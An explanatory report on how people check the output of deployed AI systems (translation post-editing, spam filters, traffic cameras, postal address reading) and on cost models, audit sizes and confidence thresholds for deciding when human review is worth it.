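# Human checking of AI output in translation, spam filtering and image detection, and the limits of automation

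## How people check the output of deployed AI systems

People confirm, correct or reject the output of many AI systems in everyday use, an arrangement engineers call human-in-the-loop. Translators correct machine drafts, officials look at photographs flagged by a camera's software, and email users rescue messages from the spam folder. The amount of checking ranges from a professional reading every word to nobody looking at all, and it depends only partly on the quality of the system. Even a system that is nearly always right can require a lot of human work if its targets are rare, its mistakes are serious or each check is slow.

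### A sentence, an email and a photograph

*LangMark* (2025), from the translation company Welocalize and Duke University, describes the usual process for translating marketing copy. Software splits the document into segments, often single sentences or short phrases, and a machine translation engine drafts each one. A linguist then goes through every segment with a glossary and a list of terms to leave untranslated, correcting errors without rewriting the rest. One draft in the LangMark collection translated "pitch", in its business sense, as the German word for tar, an error that is easy to fix once someone notices it.

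Post-editing means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. The international standard ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017) sets requirements for full post-editing, which aims at the quality of a human translation (Crossley, *ISO 18587*). Customers who need less can order light post-editing. Some projects add a second human reader. For Escribe, two professionals post-edited English health service documents into Spanish and a third proofread the result (Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-VW*).

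In *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, Kumaran lists the signals Google's filters use: the sender's network address and domain, whether a bulk sender has authenticated itself, and what users have done with earlier mail. In this account, the first person to look at a message is its recipient, who can mark it as spam or signal that the sender is welcome, and the filters learn from both. A wanted message that lands in the spam folder stays there unless the recipient looks for it.

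In Queensland, Australia, software checks photographs from roadside cameras for a phone in the driver's hand or an unfastened seatbelt. If it finds neither, the system deletes the image, according to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how people check the flagged images. An employee of the company that runs the cameras looks at each one, which software has cropped for privacy. If that employee agrees with the software, two people at the state revenue office review the image and decide whether to issue a fine. The driver can contest the fine in court.

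In 2024 the software made 208.4 million assessments (one photograph can count twice, once for phone use and once for seatbelt use). The company's staff reviewed 2.7 million of them, about 13 in every 1,000, and the first reviewer rejected roughly 19 of every 20. The revenue office reviewed 137,000 and issued 114,000 fines, some of which it later withdrew.

### Five working arrangements

At the translation agency, a person corrects every draft. This takes time for each item, and an error remains only if that person misses it. With spam filtering, nobody checks the output unless a user complains, so the only people who catch errors are those already affected by them.

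With the Queensland cameras, a person confirms each alarm before anything happens to the driver. This protects drivers from wrong accusations, but it doesn't catch offenders the software missed, because the system deletes those images without human review.

In many European breast screening programs, two radiologists traditionally read every mammogram. AI now does part of that double reading, for instance by replacing one of the two radiologists. This reduces human involvement in work that people used to do in full, whereas a camera or spam filter mostly handles volumes of material that staff never reviewed.

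On large social media platforms, software removes a post immediately, and a human reviewer may reconsider the removal if the poster appeals. The reviewers' workload therefore grows with the number of appeals, which may not match the number of mistakes because many people with a good case never appeal.

The way people check a system's output can change even if its software doesn't. WhichCar, an Australian motoring site, reports that the transport agency of New South Wales has proposed no longer having people verify images from its phone and seatbelt cameras. The agency would send fines automatically, and a person would check a case only if the driver challenged the fine. Reviewers in the state had been rejecting more than 15 percent of the seatbelt cases that the software flagged. If they were right, automatic fines would have penalized those drivers wrongly.

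### Counting errors

A made-up example is enough to define the few terms needed to compare such systems. In this example, a system examines 1,000 items, of which 50 are targets, such as spam messages or drivers holding phones.

| | Target | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags it | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| System passes it | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 20 harmless items that the system flags are false positives. The 10 targets that it passes are false negatives. Precision is the fraction of flagged items that are targets, here 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. Recall is the fraction of targets that the system flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. The base rate is the fraction of all examined items that are targets, here 5 percent.

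Accuracy, the share of all items that the system gets right, is 97 percent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that never flagged anything would score 95. A single headline number can mislead in other ways too. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. That figure is recall, which does not measure how much wanted mail ends up in the spam folder.

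Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of examined items that are targets. The machine in the table catches 80 percent of targets and wrongly flags about 2 percent of harmless items. Spam once made up 50 to 70 percent of the messages Gmail received, according to ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*. If the machine examined messages that were 60 percent spam, 98 of every 100 flags would be right. Targets are much rarer on the roads of New South Wales, where the cameras caught about one vehicle in 1,200 with a driver illegally using a phone in 2025, by figures that CarExplore quotes from the transport agency. Among 1.2 million vehicles with 1,000 such drivers, the same machine would raise 800 correct alarms and about 25,000 false ones, a precision of 3 percent.

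Queensland's figures have this shape. About four fines resulted from every 100 assessments that the company's staff reviewed. Counting from the revenue office's desk instead, the figure is 83 in 100, because the staff before it had already cleared away most of the false alarms. Any claim about the precision of a camera therefore needs a note of where the counting began. (A fine is also an imperfect stand-in for a real offense, since officials can drop a case for other reasons.)

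Most of these systems give each item a score, and operators can shift the balance between precision and recall by changing the threshold, the score above or below which the system acts alone or sends the item to a person. If the operator of the example system lowered its threshold, it might flag 120 items and catch 48 of the 50 targets. Recall would rise to 96 percent, precision would drop to 40 percent, and the reviewer would have twice as many items to check. A high number of reviews can be deliberate. The Queensland Audit Office notes that the company's many reviews let people check more of the AI's assessments while its accuracy improves. Choosing a threshold is easier when the scores are well calibrated, meaning that items with a stated confidence of 90 percent turn out to be right about nine times in ten.

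The review share is the fraction of outputs that a person looks at, 6 percent in the table. The review cost is the time or money that one check takes. The catch rate is the fraction of the machine's errors that a reviewer notices. A reviewer who spots 18 of the 20 false positives has a catch rate of 90 percent on the items they see. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can lower that rate. Escaped errors are those that nobody corrects before the output goes into use. In this example there are 12, made up of the 2 false positives that the reviewer missed and all 10 false negatives, which nobody looked at.

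### Speeding people up and doing without them

An AI system's effect on work can be described simply by the human minutes spent on each item. An accelerator is AI that reduces the time people spend on each item but still requires some for every item. A replacement handles items with no human time.

A person working alone at one minute per item would need 1,000 minutes to get through 1,000 items. If software marked the suspicious part of every item and the person still looked at each one for 24 seconds, the total would fall to 400 minutes. Here the software only speeds the person up, and the time it can save is limited because even a flawless suggestion takes time to read. If the person instead saw only the 60 flagged items, at half a minute each, the total would be 30 minutes. The system would then have replaced the person on 940 items and sped them up on the other 60, so whether it is an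 accelerator or a replacement depends on the item. Checking the system's output does not always save time, because correcting a bad enough draft takes longer than starting afresh.

The Queensland cameras are a mixture of this kind, but mostly replacement. Assuming five seconds per check, having one person check each of the 208.4 million assessments would take about 290,000 hours a year, the work of some 170 full-time staff. At the same pace, the 2.7 million that the company's employees did review would take 3,750 hours, the work of slightly more than two full-time staff.

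The state would probably never have hired 170 people to look at windshields, so this doesn't mean 168 jobs were lost. Checking so many cars was worth trying because the machine was cheap. A job also consists of many tasks, so automating one task is different from replacing the job. Machines drafted the translations for Escribe and colleagues, but linguists still had to settle the terminology. They expanded a list of 21 approved terms and 29 acronyms to 215 terms and 79 acronyms. They also decided to translate "virtual ward", meaning hospital care delivered at home, as *unidad de hospitalización virtual* instead of *sala virtual*, which one engine had kept offering. Whether employers end up needing fewer translators depends on how much these remaining tasks and the demand for translation grow, and only figures on employment and pay can show that.

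### Language models, and what accuracy leaves out

Until recently, each of these systems was built for a single task, such as translation, spam filtering or image detection. By 2026, large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots, were doing part of this work. One of the four engines that drafted the Spanish health documents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. The European Commission, which has its own translation engine, lists a language model for the EU institutions as "coming soon". Meta has begun using language models to moderate posts. Wen describes a language model at Gmail, trained on phishing, malware and spam, that blocks 20 percent more spam than before. It also reviews 1,000 times more of the messages that users report, so a user's complaint may be checked by a machine.

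Language models can correct drafts as well as write them. *LangMark* tested several models by giving them a draft together with 20 similar sentences that linguists had already translated or corrected. With these examples, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, improved on a strong commercial engine in every language tested except Portuguese. Without them, even the best models struggled to beat the engine. Not every system uses language models, though. The Queensland auditors class the road cameras as computer vision and machine learning, separate from generative AI.

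Better models do not reduce human work at any fixed rate. In the Spanish project, corrections ranged from about 6 edits per 100 words on a document drafted by the engine ModernMT to 55 on one drafted by Language Weaver, another engine. The documents from the GPT-5 system needed 34 and 39. Even at 6 edits per 100 words, the linguist had to read the whole document. Escribe and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ranking, because each engine had different texts. Also, one linguist edited all the lightly corrected documents and another edited all the heavily corrected ones, so differences between the linguists may explain some of the gap. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), specialists in language technology made more changes than translators did, by over 10 points on a similar measure. The suggested explanation is that translators know the conventions of post-editing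 and follow them.

How the output will be used matters at least as much. The European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025) says that raw text from the Commission's engine, eTranslation, serves either to give the general idea of a document or as a starting point for a human translator. The engine processed more than 890 million pages in 2025, while the Commission's translation department produced about 2.5 million, according to the European Commission's *Key figures for 2025*. Even if the department had started every page from a machine draft, those pages would make up under 0.3 percent of the engine's output. The rest went unedited to officials and other users, who could decide whether to check it. Translators work on the department's pages largely because of what they contain. More than half are lawmaking documents, and the European Commission points out that every language version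 of an EU law has the same legal effect.

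## When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth paying for when it prevents more loss than it costs. Seven numbers are enough to find out when that is.

Let q be the AI's error rate and s the share of those errors a reviewer catches. Let c be the cost of reviewing one item, r the cost of repairing a caught error, and L the cost of an uncaught error. Let h be the cost of doing one item by hand and e the error rate of a person doing so.

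### Three options

If the AI works alone, every error escapes, and the average cost per item is

qL

(This leaves out the price of running the AI, which is usually small next to a person's time.) If a person reviews each item, the operator pays c every time. A share q of the items are wrong. The reviewer catches a fraction s of those, at a cost of r each, and the rest escape at a cost of L each:

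c + q[sr + (1 − s)L]

If a person does the work by hand and nobody checks it, the cost is

h + eL

Setting the first two expressions equal gives the error rate above which review pays:

q = c / [s(L − r)]

The term s(L − r) is what a review saves when the item is wrong, namely the chance of catching the error times the gap between the loss and the repair. Setting the last two expressions equal gives the error rate above which the AI's drafts are so bad that a person should start from nothing:

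q = (h + eL − c) / [sr + (1 − s)L]

In a made-up case, a review costs $0.50 per item and catches 90 percent of errors, repairing a caught error costs $2, and a missed error costs $40. Doing the work by hand costs $2 per item and has a 1 percent error rate. If the AI's error rate is q, the expected cost per item is $40q for the AI alone, $0.50 + $5.80q for the AI with review, and $2.40 for hand work.

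| AI error rate | AI alone | AI with review | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **$0.40** | $0.56 | $2.40 |
| 5% | $2.00 | **$0.79** | $2.40 |
| 20% | $8.00 | **$1.66** | $2.40 |
| 40% | $16.00 | $2.82 | **$2.40** |

Using the AI alone is cheapest when its error rate is below about 1.5 percent. Human review of its output is cheapest from there to about 33 percent, and doing the work by hand is cheapest above that. An AI could therefore cut its error rate from 30 percent to 2 percent, and review would still be the cheapest option.

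At the lower edge of the range where checking is worth its cost, review reduces the error rate from 1.5 percent to 0.15 percent, yet reviewed and unreviewed output cost about the same. If an operator stops checking at that point, the savings on reviewers' wages roughly offset the cost of the additional errors, but users receive worse work than before.

### How the bands move

| Escaped error | One review | AI alone is cheapest below | Hand work is cheapest above |
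|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $0.50 | 28% | 70% |
| $40 | $0.50 | 1.5% | 33% |
| $400 | $0.50 | 0.14% | 13% |
| $4,000 | $0.50 | 0.014% | 10% |
| $40 | $0.10 | 0.3% | 40% |
| $40 | $1.00 | 2.9% | 24% |
| $40 | $2.00 | 5.8% | 6.9% |

Both limits fall as errors become more expensive. The lower one falls roughly in proportion, so if L rises tenfold, the AI must be about ten times as accurate before people can use its output unchecked. The upper one levels off at e/(1 − s), here 10 percent, because when errors are very costly, wages hardly matter and the better option is the one that lets fewer errors through.

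As review gets more expensive, the range of error rates where it is the cheapest option narrows at both ends. The range disappears when a review costs about $2.05, slightly more than doing the job by hand. Review can still break even at that price because, at the 6 percent error rate where all three options tie, reviewed output has fewer errors than hand work. If reviewers caught only half of the errors instead of 90 percent, the range would also narrow, to between about 2.6 and 9 percent.

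Operators can change c and s by changing what they show the reviewer. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated two ways of checking food-benefit cases in the United States before payment. In the first, a statistical model picks out risky cases, and a reviewer searches parts of each one. The simulation assumed that each part takes 10 minutes and that the reviewer has a 50 percent chance of finding and fixing whatever is wrong there. In the second, a language model flags a specific discrepancy, such as wages that do not match a pay stub. The simulation assumed that each flag takes 5 minutes to check, that the reviewer has an 80 percent chance of correcting a real error, and that one flag in five is false.

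On those figures, checking flags takes about 8 minutes per corrected error. Searching takes 20 minutes per corrected error even if every part searched contains one, and 200 minutes if one part in ten does. Across the 25 states where both methods could bring payment errors below a federal limit, the median cost of using risk scores alone was about seven times that of combining them with flags. These results depend on assumptions, and nobody has yet shown how reliably a language model finds such errors. The model also can't flag a job that the applicant never mentioned.

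### A different limit for each item

A single error rate for a whole system hides how much more harm some errors do than others. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, considers software that reads invoices and bank statements. Misreading a letter in a description is a nuisance, but reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 may send a supplier ten times the right amount. Lonkar therefore sets a separate review rule for each field.

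Call p the probability that a field is correct and z the probability that it is still wrong after a person has reviewed it. Accepting the field unseen has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and reviewing it costs c + zL. Review is the better choice when

p < 1 − z − c/L

Suppose that a review costs $0.50 and leaves a 0.5 percent chance of error. For a field where a mistake costs $1,000, a person should look whenever the software is less than 99.45 percent sure. Where a mistake costs $10, the limit is 94.5 percent. Where it costs 50 cents, the right-hand side is below zero and nobody should look at all, however unsure the software is. A single confidence limit for all fields would waste reviewers' time on some and let expensive errors through on others. (All this supposes that the stated confidence is well calibrated.)

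The rule has the same form as the earlier one. The chance that a field is wrong is q = 1 − p, so Lonkar's condition becomes q > z + c/L. If the reviewer catches a fraction s of errors, the chance that a field is still wrong after review is z = q(1 − s), and the condition becomes q > c/(sL). This is the earlier threshold when repairs are free. The only real difference is that Lonkar treats z as a fixed number, so even a field the software has certainly read correctly has some chance of being wrong after review. This allows for reviewers who change correct answers to wrong ones.

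### Checking as a search

Both rules assume that a check takes a fixed amount of time and catches a fixed share of errors. But a person can glance at a draft for ten seconds or study it for ten minutes. In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Lijo (2026) models this choice using a theory of search that Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

In this model, a draft contains at most one error that matters. If there is one, the reviewer's chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average time needed to find an error. Each extra minute adds less to that chance than the one before. When κ is 5 minutes, the chance is 63 percent after five minutes, 86 percent after ten and 95 percent after fifteen.

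A sensible reviewer goes on until another minute of looking saves less than a minute of later trouble. Measure r and L in minutes too, and that point comes when the share of drafts with an undiscovered error has fallen to

κ / (L − r)

This is the earlier threshold with κ in place of c/s. In Lijo's example, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error wastes 600, so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. If the AI's error rate q is below the threshold, checking takes more time than it saves. If q is above it, the best checking time is κ ln(q/threshold).

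| AI error rate | Best checking time | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | under 1 minute | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

The last column shows a surprising result: as the AI improves from 30 percent errors to 1 percent, its users save a lot of time, but the finished work has no fewer errors. The reviewer always stops at the same level of remaining doubt, and with a better AI they just start closer to it. The work improves once the AI is good enough that nobody needs to check it. Until then, one way to reduce the errors that get through is to make them easier to find, for instance by showing the source next to each figure. Halving κ would halve the threshold.

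A reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors however good the AI is will pass on fewer errors as the AI improves. Whether the check stays this thorough depends on the job. A translator who has to read every sentence cannot shorten the check much, but a manager skimming a report can.

The exact constancy also depends on the detection curve. When Lijo tried others, the share of escaped errors drifted with the AI's error rate. When the simulated reviewer stopped at the first error found, the share was 0.84 percent for an AI that erred 2 percent of the time and 0.60 percent for one that erred 30 percent of the time. The share was still nearly constant, though slightly higher for the more accurate AI. Lijo lists the constant escape rate among the model's untested predictions.

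### The cost of too much trust

Reviewers rarely know the AI's error rate, so they act on a guess. Suppose a reviewer thinks that the AI errs m times less often than it does. That person stops too early, and m times as many errors escape. As long as the reviewer still checks something, the total loss in minutes per draft is

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

When κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer who trusts the AI ten times too much saves about 12 minutes of their own time per draft, but the loss is 33.5 minutes once the time other people later spend on the extra errors is included. A reviewer who trusts the AI ten times too little loses only 7 minutes. Too little trust is safer than too much because unnecessary checking wastes minutes, while each missed error takes up ten hours.

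The formula holds only for this kind of search, but the direction of the effect is the same for other kinds. Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, overrating the AI never lengthens the work or reduces the errors. An experiment on AI reviewers gave the same result.

Time saved is an unreliable measure of AI's benefits. Workers may finish sooner because they have a better tool or because they have stopped looking for its mistakes, and only counting the errors left in the finished work can show which.

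### A ceiling on the speed-up

Checking also limits how much AI can speed up the work. If a task takes H minutes by hand, then even with a perfect draft, the speed-up cannot exceed H divided by the total minutes a person spends describing the task, waiting for the draft and checking it.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected work tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, and had experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. On a set of 220 tasks, a professional needed 404 minutes on average, and an expert grader took 109 minutes to assess a draft. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, produced a draft in about four and a half minutes, so counting only drafting time, it was 90 times as fast as a person.

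The advantage shrinks once a person has to read the result. Experts preferred GPT-5's draft to the professional's 39 percent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that a person would review every draft and redo the task by hand in the other 61 percent of cases. Drafting and review take 4.5 + 109 minutes and doing the task by hand takes 404, so the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That makes the work 1.12 times as fast as doing it all by hand. If the person instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the work is 1.39 times as fast. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5 percent of comparisons, trying the AI first made the work slower. By the same formula, a single try saves time only if the AI wins more than about 28 percent of the time, which is the drafting and review time divided by the time by hand.

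The assumption that every losing draft must be redone is harsh, because when other experts looked at those drafts, their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human version. Lijo therefore gives a range for GPT-5's speedup, from 1.12 to 3.56 (404/113.5). The high end assumes that no draft needs repair. Even if drafts were instant, it would rise only to 3.7.

These results are for 2025 models, and drafts have improved a great deal since. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* puts the best model at roughly 74 percent wins and ties, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9 percent for a model released in April 2026. GPT-5's 39 percent counted only wins, so the gap is smaller than it looks. If people accepted every win and tie, and drafting and review took as long as in 2025, the one-try speed-up at 84.9 percent would be about 2.3, and the ceiling would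 still be 3.56. Better drafts bring the speed-up closer to that ceiling, but raising it requires faster or fewer reviews.

### Proving that the checks can stop

To exceed the ceiling, an operator has to leave some output unreviewed. By the rules above, this makes sense once the AI's error rate is below the threshold, but the operator can only know that rate by auditing a sample.

Suppose an auditor examines k items and finds no errors. If the true error rate were q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)^k. To rule out a rate of q or more with 95 percent confidence, that chance must be 5 percent or less, so k must be at least roughly 3/q (3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20). For Lijo's threshold of 0.85 percent, the auditor needs 352 drafts in a row without an error. Lonkar calculates that a limit of 0.1 percent requires about 2,995 error-free fields.

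The number of clean items needed to show that the AI is reliable rises as errors become more expensive. In the worked example, the threshold is 1.5 percent, which takes about 205 clean items. If an escaped error cost $400 instead of $40, it would take over 2,100. The tasks where people most want to know that the AI is reliable therefore require the most checking to show it.

In the worked example, an AI with a true error rate of 1 percent would be cheaper without review, but it would get through 205 audits without an error only about one time in eight. At 0.1 percent, it would pass about four times in five. So an AI has to be well under the limit before it is likely to pass an audit of this size. The audits must also be thorough, because an ordinary review that catches 90 percent of errors will sometimes miss a bad item. The result applies only to the kind of work that the auditor sampled.

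### Fixed costs and scale

The costs so far have all been per item, but an AI system can also cost a lot to build. In the worked example, at an error rate of 5 percent, AI with review saves $1.61 per item compared with hand work. A system that cost $1,765,000 to build would therefore have to process about 1.1 million items to recover that cost.

That building cost comes from *Beyond AI Exposure*, the best-known study of the question, by a group based at MIT. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) looked at 414 visual tasks in American businesses, such as inspecting products or reading medical scans. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be, estimated what a computer vision system of that accuracy would cost over five years, and compared that cost with wages.

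The researchers' example of a bad investment is a bakery. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled takes up about 6 percent of a baker's work, so a shop with five bakers earning $48,000 each could save about $14,000 a year by automating the check. Even in the cheapest version they considered, with free data and computing, maintenance alone would cost $122,840 a year.

Most firms were in the bakery's position. Automation was worth its cost for only 23 percent of the wages that businesses paid for vision tasks, or 49 percent with the cheapest version of the system. The figure would be 88 percent if one system could serve the whole economy for each task. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen quickly, because someone would have to persuade thousands of firms to use the same product and share their data.

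The study describes costs at the time it was written. The researchers took their engineering costs from a single earlier project, and for about 40 percent of the tasks they had to extrapolate to accuracy levels beyond their data. They considered only systems good enough to take over a task completely, and they thought general-purpose models were unlikely to displace systems trained for one job. Two years later, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), describes firms as increasingly starting from general or ready-made models, which are already good enough for some tasks.

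The follow-up also allows for partial automation. The formulas above treat the AI's error rate as fixed, but a firm can pay to lower it with more data, more computing or a larger model. Each gain in accuracy costs more than the last, and eventually costs more than the labor it saves. A firm that stops there keeps people for the remaining work. Li and colleagues estimate that a single firm would find it worthwhile to automate work that makes up about 11 percent of what it pays for vision tasks, mostly through partial automation. The two studies model costs differently, so the drop from 23 to 11 percent does not mean that automation has become less attractive.

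The researchers conclude from this that firms will often stay with partial automation permanently rather than move on to full automation. Their results support this more strongly for systems built by one firm than for systems sold to many. When firms share a system, its makers can afford to make it much more accurate, and in the model the firms that adopt it typically leave only a small part of the task to people.

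Scale can matter in a small research project too. *From Manual Observation to Automated Monitoring* (2026) describes software that tracks the play of dairy calves on video from 14 farms. It puts the human work of verifying results, checking quality and training the model at 40 to 60 hours. Doing everything by hand would have taken an estimated 400 to 500 hours, though the paper's assumption of 20 to 25 hours per farm implies only 280 to 350. Doubling the number of farms would double the hours needed by hand, but much of the work on the software would not need repeating.

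### Where the formulas fail

Errors often come in groups. If software misreads the layout of one supplier's invoices, it may get every invoice from that supplier wrong. Grouping doesn't change the average cost per item, but the losses arrive all at once. It is a bigger problem for audits, and Lonkar warns against counting invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials. If errors depend on the template, 3,000 clean invoices from 30 suppliers are closer to 30 observations than to 3,000, and 30 clean observations can rule out only error rates above about 10 percent. The software and the reviewer can also make the same errors. Both may misread a blurred digit, for example, so the catch rate will be lowest on the items that most need a second look.

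The share of errors that reviewers catch, s, varies from one reviewer to another and changes for the same reviewer by the end of a shift, so it has to be measured in practice. The term is also too simple because it leaves out the correct answers that reviewers change to wrong ones. If the reviewer in the worked example did that to 1 percent of correct items, the error rate at which review becomes worthwhile would rise from 1.5 to 2.6 percent.

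L is the hardest number to find, partly because it may not be a fixed amount per error. Under the American law that prompted Chohlas-Wood's simulation, a state will have to pay part of its food-benefit costs if its payment error rate reaches 6 percent. An error that pushes a state over that line could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, but the same error costs nothing extra if it doesn't push the state over.

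By Patwardhan and colleagues' figures, trying GPT-5 once saved about $54 per task, but they acknowledge that their estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts judged roughly 3 percent of GPT-5's losing drafts to be catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If reviewers missed one catastrophic error in every thousand tasks, and each such error cost $54,000, the saving would disappear.

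The person harmed by an error often isn't the one who decides whether to check for it. Reviewers of seatbelt camera images in New South Wales rejected more than 15 percent of flagged cases. At that rate, a 50-cent check that caught nine in ten wrong flags would pay for itself if a wrong fine did more than about $4 of harm beyond the cost of correcting it. Losing an afternoon to contest a fine is worse than that for most drivers, but the transport agency's accounts don't include this harm.

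When nobody can estimate the loss from an error, Lijo suggests dividing the time the AI saves per task by the number of extra errors it lets through per task. The result is the loss per error at which the saving disappears. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those who used the model after some training in prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without the model, but their share of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher. The AI was therefore worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. A manager can judge whether a correction would take less time than that without knowing exactly how long it would take.

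That approach still allows errors to be traded against minutes. For errors that nobody should trade, such as paying the wrong person, Lonkar proposes setting a maximum rate for each kind before testing. A system that exceeds any of these limits does not qualify to run unreviewed, however much money it would save.

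## How a system decides which outputs a person sees

A system that sends only some of its output to people usually scores each answer for how likely it is to be right and compares the score with a threshold. Answers at or above the threshold go straight into use, and the rest wait in a queue for a person. This works only if the answers with low scores are the ones most likely to be wrong.

### The reject rule

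In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and handing the item to a person costs c. If the answer has a probability p of being right, using it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should therefore use the answer when

p > 1 − c

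and reject the item otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the limit is 0.8. It makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because the decision is the same. A system can therefore follow the rule with rough probabilities, as long as they fall on the correct side of the limit.

Lonkar's rule for invoice fields is a more general version of Chow's. Its limit, 1 − z − c/L, equals Chow's when an error costs 1 and the reviewer never makes mistakes.

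### Coverage against errors

Coverage is the share of items that a system handles without a person. Lowering the threshold raises coverage but usually lets more errors through. In this made-up example, a system gives each of 1,000 items one of four scores:

| Score | Items | Wrong | Coverage with the threshold here | Error rate among items handled automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1.0% |
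| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 70% | 2.1% |
| 0.80 | 200 | 40 | 90% | 6.1% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 100% | 10.5% |

With the threshold at 0.99, people review 500 items, of which 100 are wrong. At 0.80, they review only 100 items, of which 50 are wrong, so each item they review is more likely to be wrong.

The averages in the last column can understate the risk of the least certain items. Moving the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the overall error rate only from 1.0 to 2.1 percent, but 5 percent of the newly accepted items are wrong. Chow's rule avoids this problem because it uses each item's own probability.

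Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured the trade-off between accuracy and automation on 10,705 questions, nearly all of which asked a small language model to find an answer in a passage. The model was right 81 percent of the time. The researchers scored each answer with a simple classifier, trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether the answer was right. If 90 percent of the automated answers had to be right, the system could handle 85.5 percent of the questions alone. That share fell to 62.1 percent at 95 percent accuracy and 38.2 percent at 97 percent. Cutting the error rate among automated answers from 10 to 3 percent more than quadrupled the share of questions needing human review, from 14.5 to 61.8 percent.

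### Thirty years of reading addresses

The US Postal Service has used this arrangement since the 1990s. Computers try to match the address on each letter with a database. If they fail, they send an image to a remote encoding center, where a clerk called a keyer types the address. The sorting plant then puts a barcode on the letter, which stays in the automated stream, as Srihari and Setlur explain in *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service*. According to USPS's *Postal Operations*, the image often comes with whatever the computer could read, so the keyer needs fewer keystrokes.

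There were 55 centers at their peak in the late 1990s, according to USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). They once employed about 32,000 keyers, according to The Postal Record (2022), a letter carriers' magazine. By April 2024 one center was left, in Salt Lake City, with just over 730 employees. Below, the figures for 2015 come from The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016), the figures for 2024 from USPS, and the figures for earlier years from Srihari and Setlur.

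| Year | Share read by machine | Items keyed by people | Centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 35% | 24 billion | 55 (in 1998) |
| 2004 | 90% | 6 billion | 15 |
| 2015 | 99% of letters, 80% of packages | 2 billion | 1 |
| 2024 | about 99% | about 840 million (2.3 million a day) | 1 |

The percentages come from different counts, so they are only roughly comparable. Handwriting was the hardest part for computers, which sorted only 2 percent of hand-addressed mail in 1997 but about 53 percent two years later, as Mayer reported in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999).

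Each extra percentage point shortens the queue by a larger proportion as the read rate approaches 100 percent. Going from 98 to 99 percent halves the queue, while going from 35 to 36 percent barely shortens it.

A vendor can raise the read rate of any such machine by accepting less certain answers, but this also increases the number of misdirected letters. The Postal Service's 1999 contract therefore included rewards both for reading more than 75 percent of handwritten mail and for making fewer errors. In its 2004 *Postal Operations* chapter, the service reported that upgrades had raised the read rate above 90 percent while reducing the error rate. Accepting less certain answers would not by itself have reduced errors, so the machines had become better at reading.

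Keying declined because recognition improved, but also because people sent fewer handwritten letters, as USPS acknowledges. But the keyers took on parcels, large envelopes, change-of-address forms and customs declarations, so the number of images fell more slowly than the share of letters that machines couldn't read. The center's manager told The Postal Record that machines had taken over the easier mail, leaving keyers with images that took a little longer. In 2022 a keyer processed 879 images an hour on average, or about one every four seconds.

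The Tribune reported in 1994 that the Salt Lake City center would probably operate for ten years. It was still open in July 2025, when CBS News covered it in *When the USPS can't decipher bad handwriting*. At the sorting plant in the same city, about 75,000 of the 3 million letters that arrived each day, or 2.5 percent, still had addresses the machines could not read, according to Postal Times' reprint of the story. Even a very high read rate can therefore leave a lot of work for people.

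### Calibration and ranking

A threshold of 0.95 keeps errors down only if the scores are well calibrated, as they were in the made-up example. If only 85 percent of the items scored 0.95 had been right, that threshold would have let through 35 errors instead of 15, an error rate of 5 percent. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of item.

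Operators can often repair poor calibration by collecting items with known answers, checking how often answers at each score were right, and adjusting the scores to match. The scores from Alves and Vermeersch's classifier were too low, so a threshold of only 0.53 was enough for 95 percent of automated answers to be right. A standard adjustment cut the average gap between score and accuracy from 22 percentage points to less than one.

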